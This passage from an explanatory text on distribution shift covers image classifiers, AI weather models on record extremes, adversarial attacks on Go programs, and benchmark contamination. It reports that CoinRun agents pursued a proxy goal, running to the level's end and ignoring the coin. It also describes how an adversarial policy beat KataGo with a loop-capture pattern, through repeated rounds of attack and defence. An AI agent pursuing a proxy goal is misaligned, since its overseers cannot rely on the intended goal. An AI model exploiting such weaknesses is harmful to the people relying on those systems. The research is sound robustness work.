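On pixelated images, the spread was more than twenty times as large as on the standard test. A copy's standard score was also little help in predicting its accuracy on corrupted images, since none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. Larger networks first trained on 300 million other images were more accurate, but their scores were also more spread out on some corrupted images.

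D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) on four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A hospital with the fifth camera could not have used the standard results to choose between them.

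### Accuracy on the line

The main objection to this picture is that failure on new images often follows a regular pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared their accuracy on held-out images with their accuracy on images from another distribution. For many pairs of data sets, plotting one accuracy against the other gave close to a straight line, after a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. There would be no such line if accuracy on the new images were arbitrary. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version. For models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Old and new methods fell on the same line, and longer training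 or more data of the same kind moved a model along it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. In the new data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α, their width changes by a factor γ, and the line joining their centres tilts in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

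Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability function Φ used earlier. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ = 0.7, a model with an accuracy of 95% on the old data gets about 87.5% on the new, and one with 99% gets about 94.8%. The better model stays better.

The tilt has little effect because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction the classifier relies on. This holds only if the classifier was not fitted to the tilt and the tilt was not aimed at the classifier. It doesn't hold when a network that has learned to rely on hospital markers is used at a hospital with different markers, because the change affects the feature it uses.

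The objection is right that a higher score on the old test often means a higher score on new data. It also fits some of D'Amour and colleagues' results, such as those on ObjectNet, where all fifty copies failed to nearly the same degree. But their scores fell by fifty percentage points, so a consistent drop can still be large. Finding the line that relates old scores to new ones also requires labelled data from the new conditions.

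Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. In a task much like the tumour classifier's, models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new one. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation if the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but 93% if it had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

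### When better test scores go with worse results

Models with better held-out scores can also do worse on new data, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on several data sets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, an engineer who follows the common practice of keeping the model with the best held-out score will discard the models that would have worked best in the new conditions.

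Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one set of causes in *Accuracy on the wrong line*: wrong labels in the training data, a network that memorises them, and many features that are irrelevant to the task. To reproduce a wrong label, the network has to use something other than the genuine signal, so it gives small weights to irrelevant features. These weights may do little harm on data like the training data. Suppose a network gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 irrelevant features, and each feature shifts by 0.2 in the unfavourable direction in the new data. The output changes by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2, which reverses any decision made by a margin of less than 2. With 100 such features, the change would be only 0.2.

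A shortcut makes this more likely, because a network that relies on an easy feature such as the marker may neglect the harder genuine ones, which then act as further irrelevant features. Sanyal and colleagues tested this idea by training more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the type of object. When they corrupted each label with a probability of 50% and the networks memorised all the labels, the networks that were more accurate on the old distribution tended to be less accurate on the new one. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, less closely, when training stopped before the networks had memorised every wrong label.

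A noise rate of 50% is extreme. In a similar experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the relation stayed positive at low noise rates and reversed only at higher ones. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the old distribution but lowered it on the new one, because at a fixed error rate a larger set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

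## AI weather models and record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting tests a model on new data every day, and each forecast can be checked within two weeks. Learned weather models have done very well on average. But a warming climate keeps producing weather outside the historical range, and researchers disagree about how well the models forecast it.

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. A computer then predicts how that state will change by solving the equations of atmospheric motion in small time steps on a global grid. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

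A learned model uses a neural network to predict the weather instead of solving these equations. The network is usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics model. It learns from pairs of successive states to predict the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, and it forecasts further ahead by taking its own output as the next input. Most such models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere made with a physics model, but they can then produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

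Small errors in the analysis grow with time, so forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting states. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If the temperature exceeds 40 °C in 10 of 50 members, the forecast probability of that event is 20%. Some newer learned models also produce ensembles, by adding random variation to each run.

The learned models now lead on standard scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that GraphCast, a learned model that makes single forecasts, beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, and that GenCast, which makes ensembles, beat the ECMWF ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. These scores average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so rare weather hardly affects them.

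### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked only at records. For each land cell of the ERA5 grid and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not independent events. Because the records are monthly, a mild day in January can count as a heat record.

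They tested GraphCast and two similar models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES. Their main measure was the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (the time between starting a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three models beat it on wind. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat all three at nearly all lead times. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

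The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near each location's old record. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The learned models also forecast too few records and tended to miss the same ones as each other.

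Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure of extrapolation, and a soft cap resembles the way the fitted networks level off beyond their data. But one of their checks suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. They tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted to ECMWF's analyses from 2016 to 2021. Those years include both test years, so this version had been trained on the record-breaking weather, but HRES still forecast the records better.

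### What squared error does to a forecast

Another possible cause is the loss function. Suppose that, given everything known three days ahead, a town has an 80% chance of 36 °C and a 20% chance of 41 °C, and its record is 40 °C. The expected squared error of a forecast f is

0.8(36 − f)² + 0.2(41 − f)²,

which is smallest at the average, f = 37. A perfect model trained on squared error would therefore forecast 37 °C. It would never forecast a record in this situation, although one occurs a fifth of the time. A single run of a physics model would give something like 36 °C or 41 °C.

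The same thing happens in space. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model comparison supported by the World Meteorological Organization. It explains that a sharp storm forecast in the wrong place incurs two penalties, one where the forecast puts the storm and one where the storm is. A network can lower its loss by smoothing away small features that it can't place reliably.

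*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the reported weakness of AI models comes from an unfair comparison with HRES. A model such as GraphCast estimates the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes by design, while HRES gives one physically possible outcome.

They also object to scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell. In the example, a forecaster who always predicts 41 °C has no error on record days, while the model, which predicts 37 °C, is off by 4 degrees. But over all days, her root-mean-square error is 4.5 degrees and the model's is 2. Choosing test cases by their outcome rewards exaggeration, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

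Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and added other tests. In one, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by various amounts. For each amount, they counted how many records the model caught and how many of its predicted records occurred. Raising the forecasts should help a model whose only fault is that its forecasts are too muted. HRES still had fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both caught the same share of records, and it also did better than the other two models. In a second test, they chose cases in which HRES and the adjusted GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. There were far fewer such cases, but HRES was again more accurate.

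Averaging can explain why the learned models forecast too few records, but it can't by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on them. Suppose the physics run in the example gives 41 °C a fifth of the time, but no more often before a real record than at other times. On record days it is then 5 degrees too low in four cases out of five and exactly right in the fifth. Its average shortfall is 4 degrees, the same as for the forecast of 37 °C, and its root-mean-square error is slightly worse, at 4.5 degrees. This holds generally, because a random draw adds its own scatter to the error. To have smaller errors, HRES must have had better information about the coming record or tended to forecast extremes when one was likely.

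Wessel and colleagues' own data suggest that HRES did not behave like a random member of ECMWF's ensemble. On days with heat records, HRES was warmer than the ensemble average in over 80% of cases. An ordinary member of a roughly symmetrical ensemble would be warmer than the average about half the time. HRES was probably warmer so often because the ensemble was too cool in hot weather, but that doesn't fully explain why HRES also beat the learned models.

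### The reply with ensembles

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles with ensembles to avoid comparing an average with a single run. They used 2022 temperature forecasts over land from two learned models, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext2, and from the ECMWF ensemble. They also included a corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, in which a statistical formula fitted to data from 2018 and 2019 adjusts the average and spread of the members. Weather services routinely make such corrections.

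They judged forecasts of whether a record would fall mainly by the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. They fixed the record temperatures in advance and averaged the score over all cases, whether or not a record fell, so exaggerating the chance of a record worsens the expected score. In the town with a 20% chance of 41 °C, a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.8.

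| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, 72 hours ahead | Records hotter than every member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The learned models were better than the physics ensemble at every lead time from 12 to 120 hours. They also forecast records about as often as records occurred.

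The third column, which gives the share of records that an ensemble missed completely, makes physics look worse than it should. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext2 did, so a simple formula can fix much of what was wrong with the original ensemble. But the correction went too far, and the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. The third column counts only days with records, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to it. The Brier score is a safer guide, and by that measure WeatherNext2 was about 12% better than the corrected ensemble.

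The result also depends on which temperatures are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the analyses that HRES starts from. These contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, and the learned models had the better score at 84 hours. An older GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all when scored against the HRES analyses. A learned model evidently has an advantage when the reference is the data set it learned to reproduce.

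Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check, although both reference data sets also use them. WeatherNext2 beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen beat it by 7% and 16%. For each model, about half of the station records were still higher than every forecast in its ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

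This is good evidence that learned ensembles forecast record heat at least as well as ECMWF's ensemble did in 2022, but weaker evidence that they can extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues defined records using the years 1979 to 2017, so if a model was also trained on later years, its training data may already have included temperatures above some of those records. They say that there may still be limits on extrapolation, but that any such limits did not make the learned forecasts of record heat worse than the physics ensemble's. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to have similar difficulties because they learn from the same history. The 2022 results count against that for heat, but Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind.

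### Removing strong storms from the training data

A more direct way to study extrapolation is to control the model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They use "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

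Sun and colleagues trained one version of the model on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They trained another with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, removed, and further versions with these storms removed only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. A test of average accuracy would not have revealed this difference. The experiment is stronger evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the comparison with HRES, because the versions shared a design and a loss function and differed in which storms they were trained on. However, it tested one older model, so it doesn't show how a newer ensemble model would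 perform if strong cyclones were removed from its training data.

The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin did better. They could apply some of what they had learned from strong storms in other basins. A storm unlike any before it in its region can therefore still resemble storms from elsewhere in the model's training data.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, tested a learned model in a simulated climate, where running the simulation for long enough gives the true frequency of rare events. They trained the model on 100 simulated years and compared its week-long heatwaves with those in 50,000 physics simulations of summer. On its own, the model got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. Its estimate was right for one French heatwave expected about once every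 2,000 years, but only because two wrong curves happened to cross there.

The same flawed model was still useful for guiding physics simulations. Lancelin and colleagues started 400 of them and used the learned model to predict which were heading for a heatwave. They copied the promising ones, stopped others, and corrected the final probabilities for this selection. This gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years. The learned model only had to rank the simulations, because the physics model produced the extreme temperatures.

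### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

Dubai's rainfall in April 2024 was roughly twice the highest amount for the region in the training data, yet GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues take this result from *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues. The study attributes the success to similar weather elsewhere in the training data, and calls this transfer of skill between regions "translocation".

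The explanation is plausible and fits the cyclone experiment. A global model learns from all regions together, so its training data may include many examples of a kind of storm that Dubai has never had. But nobody removed the similar storms from the training data and repeated the Dubai forecast, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

The records in Zhang and colleagues' study were local, and a temperature that breaks a record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain. If translocation always carried skill from one region to another, the learned models should have had little trouble with such cases. But they underestimated the records, so the transfer seems to be incomplete, at least in models trained on squared error.

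### Better cyclone tracks, weaker winds

A cyclone forecast can put the storm in the right place and still get its strength wrong. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) scored position and strength separately. They selected 53 tropical cyclones from 2025 with winds of at least 64 knots (about 119 km/h), and compared tracks for the 41 that enough members of each ensemble had reproduced. For about 90% of these 41 storms, WeatherNext2 (research name FGN) gave the storm's true positions a higher probability than the ECMWF ensemble did. The operational GenCast did so for 78%.

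Both learned models underestimated the strongest winds in the first part of the forecast, while the physics ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed within 10%. In the learned models, storms with stronger winds still had lower central pressures, almost as consistently as in ECMWF's analyses.

The weak winds may come from the training data, ERA5, which understates cyclone winds by more than either learned model did in this comparison. Developers later adjusted both models to ECMWF's sharper analyses, but the distribution of the models' winds stayed close to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues don't claim to have shown that ERA5 is the cause. If it is, the models have learned a bias in their training data, which is a different problem from failing to extrapolate beyond it.

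Better training examples might fix this fault. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global analyses and a database of historical cyclones. Its developers report that on storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. Learned models have usually been weak at forecasting intensity. An independent test would make the developers' claim more convincing.

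Chalumeau and colleagues mention an exception to the result on tracks. In another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics ensemble forecasts tracks better than the learned ensembles tested there. Their own study included only storms that had already occurred, so it can't measure how often a model forecasts a cyclone that never forms.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) groups 104 storms in the north-west Pacific by the shape of their paths. It compares Pangu-Weather with HRES, starting both from ECMWF data.

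| Path | Storms | Pangu-Weather's average track error compared with HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Looping | 7 | 32.9% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |

Pangu-Weather had its largest advantage on looping storms, the rarest kind, so the number of similar training examples doesn't determine the ranking by itself. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that sudden turns depend on the fine structure of the storm's core, which the learned model blurs. The percentages are rough because the two unusual groups contained only 7 and 14 storms.

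In December 2022, a record cold front crossed the US High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that three to four days ahead, learned models placed the front more accurately than operational physics models, which moved it too slowly, but did not reproduce the steep temperature drop. One suggested explanation is that the learned models had picked up the speed of a typical front, which happened to be close to the speed of this one.

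### How far the evidence goes

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons of learned and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. They found that, for extremes within the range of past weather, learned models were mostly better on temperature and cyclone tracks, while physics models were more often better on intensity, such as a storm's peak winds. Only a handful of the studies included results on record-breaking events, and these generally favoured physics models. But almost all of them tested learned models trained on squared error, and the review excluded preprints, including Wessel and colleagues' study.

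The evidence that physics-based models predict record-breaking weather better than learned models is therefore strongest for learned models that make single forecasts, such as GraphCast. HRES beat those models on record heat, cold and wind, in two separate years and by several measures. On record heat, newer learned ensembles have at least matched the ECMWF ensemble and probably passed it, but the evidence comes mainly from one year and the ranking depends partly on the reference data. Nobody has published an equally broad comparison of ensembles on record cold or wind.

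The evidence on rainfall is less clear. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out because ERA5's data on it have large regional biases. *MAUSAM* (2025) compared learned models with rainfall observations from the 2022 Indian monsoon and found that they systematically underestimated extreme amounts. The models also produce a forecast only every six hours, so they miss much of the variation in short bursts of rain. Other comparisons that Messori and colleagues reviewed favoured learned models, especially those with finer grids. In one of these comparisons, every model, including HRES, underestimated the heaviest rain.

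The review's most consistent result concerns combinations of the two methods. Some use a learned model to correct a physics forecast, and others steer a physics model towards the large-scale weather pattern that a learned model predicts. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecasts at the boundaries of a regional physics model instead of a global physics model's forecasts. This increased the lead time of useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days to 8.5 days.

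## Superhuman Go programs beaten by amateurs

In a board game, the opponent chooses half the moves and can use them to steer a program into positions it handles badly. In 2022, researchers did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and won nearly every game.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. If the opponent fills the last empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board.

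### How KataGo learned

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo started from random moves, with no human games to copy, and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then tries out continuations. At each step it follows the move c with the highest value of

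V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average outcome the network has predicted after move c, and P(c) is the probability the network gave c before any search. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and n(c) is the number of times it has tried c. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried. Each try is called a visit, and KataGo plays better with more visits per move.

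After the games, training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its win estimates closer to the results. The improved network then plays the next games. The main training run in Wu's paper took 19 days and produced 4.2 million games. Random noise in the choice of moves adds some variety, but the same program plays both sides, so the training distribution consists of positions that KataGo reaches against itself. These are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

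### An opponent trained against one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the attacker, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers allowed themselves to run that network on any position but not to inspect its parameters. Since an untrained attacker would have lost every game, it first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

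The first attacker won because KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and ended the game while it was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker. They estimate that 128 visits per move are enough for KataGo to beat the best humans, but the second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. With ten million visits per move, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

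The attacker wins by setting up an unusual pattern. It places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with a chain that forms a closed loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. In one game this took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have saved the loop at any time before move 189. The Go expert who analysed the game thought even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

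KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the group.

The false estimate probably also makes the search less useful. If V(c) is nearly the same for every move, the formula distributes visits roughly in proportion to P(c), so the search mostly follows the network's first preferences until it reaches a continuation that ends in the capture. More visits help. In ten positions where KataGo had played a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten with 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games it lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

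One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the pattern from the attacker's games. He was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the American Go Association. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. People have since used the same pattern against several other top programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

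### Why ordinary tests missed it

The attacker is a poor Go player. Another of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it reached only a beginner's rank on the public server. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. A single strength rating for each player can't represent this cycle.

Engineers usually measure a Go program's strength by its results against other strong players. During KataGo's 19-day training run, a new network replaced the current one if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it. Both networks had learned from the same kind of games, and nothing in that training would have led either to steer towards a looped group. Go enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

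An average win rate can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a program loses whenever a certain pattern appears, and the pattern appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. (Looped groups are very rare, but their real frequency is unknown.) A test of 200 games would have a 0.2% chance of including the pattern, and a test would need about 300,000 games to have a 95% chance. Even in a test that large, the pattern would lower the win rate by only about 0.001 percentage points, which is far too little to notice.

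An opponent who can produce the pattern in 97% of games makes it 97,000 times as common as in ordinary games. As explained earlier, the error rate in use can be as high as the old rate multiplied by the largest such increase. Here that limit is 0.001% × 97,000, or 97%. The low average error rate was correct for ordinary games, but all the failures were in one small region that the opponent could reach on purpose.

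### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting some of its training games from hand-written positions with looped groups, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat that attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

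In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The table shows their main results.

| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Earlier loop attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
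| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Earlier loop attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New loop attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New loop attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

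Against the gift attacker, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. This weakness is unrelated to loops. More search made both the gift attacker and the loop attacker in the first row less effective. The loop attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

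In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With a moderate amount of search, each KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. However, attackers kept finding new versions of the loop that differed in size or in the stones inside. A person would hardly notice the difference and would find each version about equally easy to defend against. The new loop attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used for the final KataGo, but its low win rate at 4,096 visits shows that the defence gave real protection.

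The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large loops. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, but it also lost to loops. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without having trained against it.

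The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it, but other evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a million games between strong human players instead of on self-play. On 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack had a 70% chance of working against a purely convolutional network. Perhaps the weakness arises because large loops are rare in both human and self-play games.

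A network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers reduced that figure to 24%. This is a clear improvement, but it was measured on a fixed set of games, and KataGo's first repair also did well against a fixed attacker. A fairer test would be to train a new attacker against the mixed network.

Defending against a known attack takes little computing, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make the programs robust. But in the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method that looks for situations in which a game-playing program fails, without training an opponent. The newest KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't establish how vulnerable later versions are.

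### An agent that ran past the coin

KataGo's skill failed in unfamiliar positions. In other cases the skill carries over to new conditions but the aim does not. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a program, called an agent, to collect more of a numerical reward. (KataGo's training, with a reward for winning, is one form of this.)

CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran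 to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, the agent still acts capably but pursues something other than what its training rewarded, so it earns little reward. During training, reaching the coin and going to the right earned exactly the same reward. The end of the level worked as a shortcut, much like the hospital markers in the X-rays.

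To separate this from incompetence, they ask whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by some fixed rule for moving, with no goal. If the reward is low and the goal explanation makes the path more probable, the agent counts as misgeneralising its goal. In a small maze where they could do the calculation, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that walked to the goal's old location and 7% for one that got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation is impractical for larger problems, so the CoinRun result relies on watching what the agents do.

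Behaviour can still narrow down the aim. To test whether the agents were heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that an agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

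The agents missed the coin much less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels. This kind of fix generalized to new cases much better than KataGo's did, but CoinRun is a far simpler game, and nobody was searching for levels on which the fixed agents would fail.

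Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm by pursuing the wrong goal. That is plausible for powerful systems, but the experiment is evidence only that the failure occurs, since missing a coin in a video game is harmless.

### When rare failures matter

Looped groups are too rare to matter for most people who use KataGo. At one game in 100,000, someone who plays 1,000 games a year would meet the problem about once a century and lose one game. Such rare failures don't matter whenever the cases in use resemble the test cases, nobody is looking for failures, and a single failure does little harm.

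An error that is rare in ordinary use can become common when someone gains by causing it, as a spammer does by getting past a filter, because the attacker decides how often it occurs. Finding the weakness in KataGo took a lot of computing, but afterwards Pelrine could exploit it without a computer's help, even against programs whose networks he had never examined. A person would learn from such a loss, but a program that is no longer being trained can lose the same way in the next game.

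Rare failures can also matter without an attacker if there are many cases or each failure is serious. If driverless cars failed on one trip in 100,000, a fleet that made a million trips a day would fail ten times a day. A change in conditions can make a rare case common. In CoinRun's original training levels, the coin was always at the end, so testing the agents on more levels of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. They failed once the researchers moved the coin.

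## Language models on problems unlike their training text

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. For the sine wave and the X-rays, researchers knew the training data and could tell which inputs were outside it. The companies behind the leading language models don't publish their training text, and it is too large for anyone to read. So when a model solves a hard problem, an outsider can't tell whether the problem was new to it, or, when it fails, whether the problem was unlike the training text or just difficult.

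Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models on data they made themselves, and these models have mostly failed on new problems. Others write new problems and keep them secret, and the largest models have recently done very well on these.

### Test problems in the training text

A test is contaminated if its problems or their answers appear in the training data. The score then partly measures memorization, and the guarantee for a held-out test no longer applies.

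One well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose scores developers routinely reported when they released a model. Its 500 problems come from real faults that programmers fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. The projects are public, so the original fixes may be in any model's training text.

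OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the test. The auditors had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had 15 turns to draw out details. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification code to recite details of both, including the line numbers of the change. OpenAI gives examples but no count, so it is unclear how much of the test each model had memorised. A model may also have benefited from seeing a fix that it can't recite.

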